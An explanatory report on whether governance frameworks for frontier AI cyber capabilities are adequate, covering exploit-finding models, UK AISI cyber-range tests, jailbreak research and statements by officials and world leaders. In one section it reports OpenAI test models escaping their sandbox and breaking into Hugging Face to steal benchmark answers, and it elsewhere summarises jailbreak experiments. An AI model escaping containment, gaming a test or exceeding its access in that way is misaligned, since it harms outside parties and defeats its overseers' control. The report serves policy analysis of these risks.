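# Governance frameworks for dangerous AI capabilities: why officials say none is yet adequate

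## What is a dangerous dual-use capability, and what must a framework for it do?

A governance framework for dangerous AI capabilities is the set of rules, institutions and procedures that a society uses to find out what its most powerful AI models can do and to limit the harm people do with them. Researchers and governments have debated the design of these frameworks since about 2023. The debate became urgent in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software with almost no human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and software developers. During 2026, central bankers, UN officials and heads of government said that no adequate framework existed for such models. To test that claim, we need some idea of what the capability is and what an adequate framework would have to do about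 it.

### Capability, risk and harm

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Unlike a chess program, a general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing code, drafting letters and answering questions about virology. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can see what customers ask for and can end a customer's access. The developer of an open-weight model permanently gives up that control by publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that attackers can use such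 a model offline and outside any oversight.

The same survey defines a capability as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them in specific conditions. Risk is the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a safeguard is a measure meant to prevent that harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for malicious code. Tests of a model measure its capability, but officials worry about risk, which also depends on factors outside the model, including who can use it and how well defended their targets are. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), a policy statement by the developer of ChatGPT, also ties risk to the user and the level of access, though OpenAI has a commercial reason to favour wide release.

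So far, attackers are known to have used few of the software flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a count by a security company, traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic's work and identified only two that attackers had used. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) put the share for all AI-discovered flaws at about 1% in July. These rates are weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could use Anthropic's model. They cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and Anthropic meant to report the flaws it found and kept the model away from the public.

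A capability is dual-use when it can be used both to protect and to harm. How dangerous it is depends on how severe the harm could be and how many people the model would enable to cause it. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) estimate the offensive value of a model's answer in roughly this way, from the harm a completed attack would do and how much the answer raises the attacker's chance of completing it. An answer that an amateur could have found with a search engine adds little. By that standard, Mythos Preview added a lot, since Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for exploits in the evening and had a working one by morning.

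### One flaw, two paths

The most valuable thing a cyber-capable model can find is a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so that no patch (corrected code) exists. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that had existed for 17 years in the part of FreeBSD, a free operating system, that shares files over a network. The code copied data from an incoming message into a 96-byte space, but checked only that the data did not exceed 400 bytes. A sender could therefore write up to 304 bytes past the end and take over the server from anywhere on the internet, without a password.

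Anthropic's researchers put the program's source code in a sealed environment with the model and asked it, in essence, "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." After several hours and hundreds of files, the model described the flaw and wrote an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. The exploit was too long for the space available, so the model split it across six messages. The last message added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in as administrator.

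The finding can then be used to fix the flaw or to exploit it. To get the flaw patched, somebody confirms that it is real and serious, reports it privately to the maintainers (the people who look after the code), and waits while they write a correction. By the industry's convention, as Anthropic describes it, the finder discloses the flaw publicly 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. To mount an attack, somebody finds machines that run the vulnerable version, delivers the exploit to them, avoids detection, and then steals data or shuts the system down.

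An observer who saw only the opening request could not tell whether it would lead to an attack or a defense. Asking for an exploit does not identify an attacker either, since in this case the defenders asked for one. Their prompt told the model to "please write exploits so we can submit the highest severity ones". They had a sound reason, because reading the code suggested that a standard protection would block the attack, and only a working exploit showed that the protection did not apply at this spot.

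The two paths separate when the finder either writes to the maintainers or looks for victims. Linder and colleagues illustrate this with a series of escalating requests. A user first asks a model to scan a private body of code for errors, then for security flaws, and then to write an exploit for whatever it finds. Only the last request is to search the internet for vulnerable machines and run the exploit against them. Even that is lawful when the owner of the machines has hired the user to test them, but the evidence is a contract that the model doesn't have. An attacker can also avoid making the last request by asking the model for the pieces one at a time and doing the rest with other tools. So the company that hosts the model sees the requests but often not what the user does next. That information is split between the maintainers, who may receive a report, and the victim, who sees the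 attack.

Developers have tried to infer intent from a request's wording, but this worked poorly in the studies that measured it. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models they tested refused or answered evasively 12.2% of all the requests and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. Students who said they had authorisation were refused more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%), possibly because attackers make the same claim. The models date from 2024, so the rates today may be quite different, but the difficulty has lasted. Linder and colleagues found three frontier models that refused one request and complied with another for identical actions because the opening words differed.

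A developer also cannot easily leave out the ability to attack software while keeping the ability to repair it. Carlini and colleagues did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack. That ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at writing patches. But the two skills can advance unevenly. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested models on attack and repair in five software environments that had never been public, so the models could not have remembered the answers. The models scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments and lower in three. In 92 of 524 test intervals, a different exploit succeeded after the first was stopped.

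A patch can also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work back to the flaw. Users install patches late, which gives attackers time to exploit it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft had issued the relevant fix. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview recent fixes to the Firefox browser's script engine, and it produced its first working exploit in just under an hour. The median wait between a fix appearing in Firefox's public code and reaching users was 19 days. An exploit is still only one step of a real attack, but it used to be the step that needed the scarcest expertise.

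In November 2026, the patching of a critical flaw in Java, a programming language that most large companies rely on, went about as well as one could hope. Researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to find the flaw, and Oracle, which maintains Java, released a patch (Otto, 2026, *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA urged organisations the same evening to install it at once (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*). Organisations then had to install the patch before anyone able to read it could work out how to exploit the flaw. Attackers may even be able to start before a patch is released. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) relays an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can build exploits from public clues about a flaw, which undermines the agreed silence before disclosure. Patching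 in haste also carries risks. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, list outages in a single week at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase, among others, as signs that rushed patches were breaking systems.

### Material that can be locked up, and code that cannot

Controls on nuclear weapons rely on the fact that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making either takes large industrial plants, and inspectors can weigh the material and seal its containers. Dangerous pathogens are harder to control because a small sample can be grown into a large one. But an attacker still has to obtain regulated materials and laboratory equipment and carry out difficult procedures. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider these serious obstacles for novices, even with AI help.

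Exploits and model weights can be copied for no more than the cost of storage. The nearest equivalent to uranium in nuclear control is the hardware, since training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide. Governments can count this hardware while a developer is training a model, but doing so helps much less once the weights are public or stolen, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Some proposals for international rules still borrow from nuclear control.

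### Seven functions of a framework

In *Claude Mythos*, an opinion article for an association of privacy professionals, Crespo argues that AI now belongs with aviation and nuclear power, where safety and oversight come before large-scale deployment. Earlier policy papers had gone into more detail. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for safety standards and ways to secure compliance, ranging from voluntary certification to supervisory authorities and licences, and judged that voluntary measures would probably be insufficient. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) listed duties that a law could place on developers, including risk assessments and security measures. These proposals and the practice of older regulated fields suggest seven functions for a framework.

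| Function | What it requires | Example from an established field |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the capability | Competent testers find out what the model can do | Medicines: a company must run clinical trials before it may sell a new drug |
| A threshold that triggers action | A level of ability, fixed in advance, at which something has to happen | Nuclear safety: a reactor shuts down automatically when power or pressure passes a preset limit |
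| An authority with power to act | A body that can delay, restrict or stop a model | Aviation: the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes |
| Conditions on access | Rules on who may use the capability, and for what | Medicines: after approving thalidomide in 1998, the United States let only registered doctors prescribe it |
| Verification | Outsiders check that developers and users keep to the rules | Nuclear safety: the US regulator stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants |
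| Enforcement | A breach costs more than compliance | Medicines: the drug maker Ranbaxy agreed in 2013 to pay $500 million in the United States over adulterated drugs |
| Response to incidents | Someone takes charge when harm occurs, limits it and finds the cause | Aviation: international rules oblige the country where an airliner crashes to open an investigation |

These seven functions are the standard for judging frameworks in the rest of this report. A single treaty body could perform them, or companies, national regulators and courts could divide the work, as they do in aviation. Anyone who thinks existing institutions suffice is in effect saying that they already cover this work. The functions also depend on each other. A test result changes nothing unless a threshold is attached to it, and a threshold that only the developer can enforce is a voluntary commitment. The FreeBSD case also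 limits how some of the functions can work for cyber-capable models. Conditions on access will have to depend largely on who the user is and whose machines are involved, because the wording of a request reveals so little, and incident response will have to work in hours or days.

A framework exists on paper once somebody has published its rules. To be in operation, it also needs trained staff, money and a record of use, such as completed tests, a delayed release or a paid penalty. The 90-day disclosure convention is a small example of the gap between the two. It has deadlines, known roles and years of practice, yet by VulnCheck's count, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings by November 2026 and marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic's record may trail the actual repairs, and VulnCheck sells competing information about flaws. But it is hard to dispute that fixes were falling further behind findings,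 since Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes since September. Some of the reports were also wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reviewed 34 of them and decided that 19 did not describe a vulnerability.

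## What can current models do in cyber operations, and who measures it?

Of the seven functions, governments have probably done the most on measuring the capability. The most detailed public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In April 2026 it found a model that could sometimes take over a weakly defended network. By December it had found two models that took over a much better defended network in every run they completed.

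### Mythos Preview in April

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that AISI ran on Anthropic's model. The simpler kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks.

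Each of these challenges tests one skill, while an attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model can attempt a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

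AISI concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once somebody had given it access to the network. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. However, the test may have understated what the model could do, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and results were still improving up to that limit. The model failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates a site with industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer network there, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

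By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to an AISI update that Shah (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

AISI had planted the weaknesses in these ranges. ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that academic researchers published in May, instead uses real flaws in widely used software and tests whether a model can turn a reported flaw into a working exploit. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 120 and GPT-5.4 54. Every other combination of model and tools solved fewer than 15. So in the spring very few models could do this to any degree, and even the best one failed at more than four in five tasks. Exploits like the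 one for FreeBSD were real, but Mythos Preview could not produce one for every flaw it was given.

### The December range

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, built with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's cyber defense agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find its own route through a network that security specialists had designed and reviewed.

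The network had separate zones for office work, system management and research, each with its own accounts. Administrators used a dedicated machine, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and protective software ran on the computers. A model started on a connected machine with no password for the network. AISI told it only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research zone.

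OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardest cyber test. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

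*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's many caveats about the result. The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what they can do, and the public would not get the same help from them. The protective software worked automatically, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked the latest patches.

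The test also had a setup error. AISI had meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach the protected internal services directly. So the result is weak evidence of how well these models can break into a company from outside, but much better evidence of what they can do once inside.

The absence of defenders probably matters more than the router. A competent security team has a long time to notice an intruder who needs 15 hours, and these models may not have become better at hiding. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the private testing company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two were level on evasion, at 52% and 51%.

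Irregular also saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the top level of its own scale for cyber capability. Under the 2025 version of its policy, a model could reach that level by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI believes its results support the rating. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", since Zero Energy was well designed but ran with some protections off.

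In some ways the range would have been harder to attack than a real company's network, because it had no employees to trick and no forgotten old machines. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on, and it is hard to tell whether that made attacks easier or harder. AISI expects that better tools, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could all improve on the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

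It is also uncertain how much difference the safeguards would have made. OpenAI tested Astra on requests meant to get around its rules on cyber assistance, and Astra refused 91.5% of them, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's refusals. OpenAI has other protections, including monitoring of accounts it considers risky, but an attacker can also try more than once.

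### A test that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked a real company during an internal test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both made less likely to refuse cyber tasks. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but according to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw and used it to escape. They then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test's answers, so they broke into its live systems and took the answers. OpenAI's evidence suggests that the models were only trying to solve the test.

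OpenAI's security team spotted the unusual activity, and Hugging Face had stopped the intruder and begun to contain the damage by the time the two companies got in touch. But when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI publicly identified its own models five days later.

OpenAI mainly concluded that "model security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". It also concluded that the skills AISI had measured in simulations work in real settings. It shut the prototype down and tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow research. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of events, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. OpenAI's findings were preliminary, and it promised a fuller technical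 report.

The incident is a problem for any framework that takes effect when a developer releases a model, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype and there was no customer to vet. The test itself created the danger, since measuring the most a model can do means removing the safeguards that normally restrain it. This was not the only such case. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

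The July break-in also complicates the December result, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in it and later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The prototype may have carried out most of the break-in, but a developer still can't treat failure on AISI's hardest range as proof that a model is safe to leave unguarded.

### Does the capability belong to the model?

These results are all about named models, and most proposed rules also aim to control the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that this focus is a mistake. They say that current measures overstate harm, and that abilities are attributed to the model when they belong to a larger system. That system includes the prompt and the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up the work and checks the results).

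The researchers' evidence on harm comes from jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. They set five copies of a very small model to work together on jailbreaking two larger ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The copies asked for instructions for explosives, a phishing email and help breaking into a computer, making 225 attempts on each target. An AI judge scored 60.9% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude as successes. One of the researchers then read every response the judge had passed and counted only those with concrete, usable steps. GPT-4o's rate fell to 45.8%. Claude's fell to zero, because the judge had often mistaken its neatly structured refusals for help.

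The exact figure is weakly supported because it comes from a single reader who kept no record of individual decisions. But three automated graders using a published scoring guide also put Claude far below GPT-4o, at between 1.9% and 11.6%. A regulator that banned any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have banned both despite this difference. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that avoids part of this problem by giving a score of zero when a publicly available tool would have produced an equivalent result.

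For their second claim, Riegler and colleagues wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws. A full harness built around the same kind of small model found all nine. It included a search for suspicious code patterns, hand-made test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors. When the researchers switched off the hand-made parts, including the pattern search and test inputs, but kept the error detector, the model triggered none of the flaws and identified the right line of code for only two. The researchers acknowledge that the perfect score means little because they had tuned the harness on these same nine flaws, so they rely on the difference between the two scores as evidence.

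The AgentFlow project found the same effect with much stronger models. With the model held fixed, success on a set of 89 tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. The project also used an automated search for better harnesses, which helped an open-weight model find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, two of them critical.

The criticism about harm, as Riegler and colleagues state it, largely does not apply to the December results. AISI counted a run as a success only if the model obtained the credentials that control the research zone, rather than asking a judge whether an answer looked dangerous. For the reasons AISI listed, the results do not establish whether the same model would do comparable damage in the real world.

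The criticism that models get credit for what their harnesses do also looks weaker for the newest models. Riegler and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the harness, and they say they cannot tell what a larger model would do without one. Zero Energy is close to the opposite experiment, since it tested three models on the same network with the same goal. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Unless AISI gave the Astra models much better harnesses than it gave GPT-5.6 Sol, most of that difference comes from the models. They also built their own tools during the runs, which the harness had to do for the small model in Riegler and colleagues' study.

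A test shows only what a model did with the tester's prompts, tools and budget, so its result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone with a better harness may get more. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that this is also the best argument for restricting access, because nobody can tell in advance what others will get out of a model. They consider restriction necessary but not sufficient, and want whoever builds the harness to have a duty to assess the whole system.

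European law has no clear name for that role. The European Commission's guidance treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, and a harness uses none. Riegler and colleagues intend the duty to assess one's own tools for the evaluators, integrators and buyers whose figures governments and companies rely on, not for attackers, who would ignore it.

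They also doubt that restricting one model gains much time. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI published results for a second developer's model, which scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. (AISI's earlier figure for Mythos Preview was 73%, so a three-point gap means little.) Withholding Mythos Preview from the public may still have protected the products whose flaws it had found, but within a month a second company had a model with similar general ability.

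### How manageable is the danger?

A model that can break into networks is less alarming if ordinary defenses still work against it. Some security officials stress that the underlying problem is ordinary. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that the risk had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. After its April tests, AISI recommended familiar remedies: regular updates, tight control over who can log in to what, and thorough logging.

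Software makers are also patching faster. Some now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux project patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation by early November (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This is the best evidence for the calmer view, though it has the same weaknesses as the low exploitation rates for AI-discovered flaws.

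Horne still warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the same agency, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. The Astra models also devised their own techniques in the December tests, which makes it harder to maintain that AI brings nothing new. The NCSC responded to the tests in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), writing that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

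Others think the danger is manageable if defenders have models as good as the attackers'. After the July incident, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender". His company had used open-source models to reconstruct the attack. Willison thought the episode was the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models was harming software security. Delangue's business depends on open models, and attackers can download them too. But restricting access leaves developers to decide which defenders get the best tools.

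### The government evaluators

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the government set it up in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. AISI depends on developers to give it models before release. Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood describes AISI's task as establishing whether the model really was a step change. AISI was well placed to judge this because it had run the same tests on earlier models.

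OpenAI let AISI test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Such cooperation is valuable because only the developer can supply a version with the safeguards switched off. Without one, AISI could not separate the model's skill from the effect of its refusals. But OpenAI launched the model within about a week of the tests, and AISI published its results on 1 December, so companies that had to defend their networks did not see the results until about two weeks after the launch.

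Voluntary access also leaves gaps in coverage. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers three models, all from OpenAI. AISI said it expected to test other developers' models on the range in the future. Until it does, these results can't show whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous compared with those of other developers.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce's standards agency. It started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025. It too was set up to test models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

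CAISI's work has nonetheless influenced a binding decision. In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, reportedly because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. CAISI's researchers then tested the models' safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong", which gave the government evidence for restoring access. It lifted the order on 30 June, with conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity.

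Neither AISI nor CAISI was set up with the power to stop a release. If either finds a model too dangerous, it can tell the developer, warn the public or persuade another part of government to act. The European Commission, by contrast, has had the legal power since August 2026 to request access to the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them and, if necessary, restrict their availability.

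## Which officials say there is no adequate framework, and what do they mean?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and within days senior officials were warning that the world was not ready for it. By late November, the heads of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB) and the United Nations, along with 22 political leaders in a joint appeal, had called for something better than what existed. Their original statements differ a good deal, and some have little to do with rules for AI companies.

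### Warnings from the IMF and central banks

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, spoke to CBS on 12 April, just after the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's model. According to CBS News' *Full transcript* (2026), she wanted more attention to "the guardrails that are necessary to protect financial stability". The interviewer, Margaret Brennan, said, "Those don't really exist right now." Georgieva answered that the world as a whole does not have the ability "to protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks", and added that "time is not our friend on this one".

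It was Brennan, not Georgieva, who said outright that no guardrails exist. Georgieva's claim was about defending the monetary system, and she called for central banks and other financial institutions to pay attention and work together. She did not mention rules for AI developers, unless she meant "guardrails" to cover them.

The IMF and the World Bank opened their spring meetings in Washington the next day. The finance officials there had "far more questions than answers" about Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026). The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, told an interviewer that week that the consequences would be unimaginable if the model fell into the wrong hands, according to a paraphrase in an article carried by Longport.

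Joachim Nagel, who heads Germany's central bank, had a more practical complaint about access. Free Malaysia Today's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* noted that Anthropic was working with a group of mostly large American companies, and that firms elsewhere worried about missing the chance to prepare. Nagel told a conference in Rome on 21 April that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misuse, but he argued for wider access on the grounds of fair competition.

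Georgieva returned to the subject in June while presenting the IMF's annual assessment of the eurozone economy in Brussels. She said that Mythos was "just the beginning" and that in the wrong hands such a model "can be used to destroy the financial system". According to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*, this time she did point to a missing institution, a world cybersecurity organisation, but said that in the current geopolitical climate it was "hard to imagine that we can have one". She therefore advised governments to budget for security fixes, because "patching costs money". She also said rich countries should help poor ones defend themselves, since attackers will look for the weakest link in a connected financial system.

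Lagarde gave her fullest statement on 17 June in Venice, at a symposium on work in the age of AI. She argued that financial crises had destroyed more jobs and savings than technology ever had, and that AI could cause one. According to The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026), she called for global governance of AI modelled on the agreements that limited the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The article paraphrases the comparison, so it is unclear how closely she meant it to apply. The statement that no such treaties exist for AI is the article's own.

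Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, and in return the other parties promised to share peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain for AI would address both Nagel's and Georgieva's complaints, since it would combine limits on dangerous uses with access for countries that do not build frontier models. The United States would have to agree to both the limits and the access.

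In the same speech, Lagarde spoke about Europe's dependence on a handful of companies in one country. Access to the most advanced models had been cut off the weekend before, apparently because of the American export-control order. She called this a reminder of how vulnerable Europe was, according to a translation by the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. She did not expect regulation to solve the problem. Even good rules could not stop AI, she said, but Europe could prepare for it. The ECB had already put 109 banks through a simulated AI-powered cyberattack, and Lagarde planned to write to their chief executives about investing in resilience.

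### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September, heads of government took up the issue. Responding to public warnings from AI researchers, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026, in Norwegian). He began texting other leaders, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, 2026).

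Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the result on 21 September. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), begins with AI's benefits and then turns to systems that had recently got round the safeguards on their tests and broken into real computers, which fits OpenAI's accident in July. The leaders made three requests:

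1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, by qualified evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards. They should be more open, partly by sharing reports of serious safety incidents, and should make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust.
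3. Members of the UN should build on the international mechanisms they already have and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The Call's wording is weaker than its title. Its request to companies mentions "mandatory" testing, but only a law can make a test mandatory for a company's competitors, and its request to governments mentions standards but not laws. The proposed institution could call a meeting once a model had crossed a threshold, but the leaders did not suggest that it could delay or restrict the model. Of the seven functions of a framework, the Call covers measurement, thresholds and verification fairly well and includes incident reporting, but it has nothing on penalties. Vague wording such as "explore", which commits nobody to anything, probably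 helped to win signatures.

Representatives of 20 countries signed at the launch: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Most were presidents or prime ministers, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates. There were 22 signatories in total, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Other leaders can still join.

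Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps by counting Finland twice. She also listed the major AI powers that had stayed out: the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India. This is a serious weakness because the developers of Mythos Preview and the Astra models are American. The signatories can set conditions for selling such models in their own markets, but none of them governs the United States.

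France is not a signatory of the Call, although President Emmanuel Macron was discussing AI regulation with Carney at about the time it took shape, and his government pressed the UN Security Council to take up AI that same week. France instead signed a later document with a similar title, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which appeared on 9 November and cites the earlier Call with approval. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first governments to sign. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Google and Meta were not on that first list.

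The Paris signatories went further than the September ones by promising strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. Those authorities would oversee compliance, and independent outsiders would evaluate the models. The signatories also undertook to build on existing frameworks to establish a common one for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, so they evidently did not think the existing ones were enough. But the document is a declaration, and a promise to obey national authorities means little in a country that has none. The published texts also differ on an important word. The English version on the French president's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes "verification" among the areas where the signatories agree results are urgently needed, along with transparency, incident reporting and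 risk management. The Canadian version omits it.

Britain's absence from the September list does not seem to reflect opposition. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers "committed to explore" cooperation, including sharing good practice in testing and securing models through AISI and its Norwegian counterpart. But the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal rights or obligations.

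### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At its close, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told reporters that protections against AI's risks were still fragmented and that governments too often "are playing catch-up". He said "we need a common foundation for AI safety" and called on UN members to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026).

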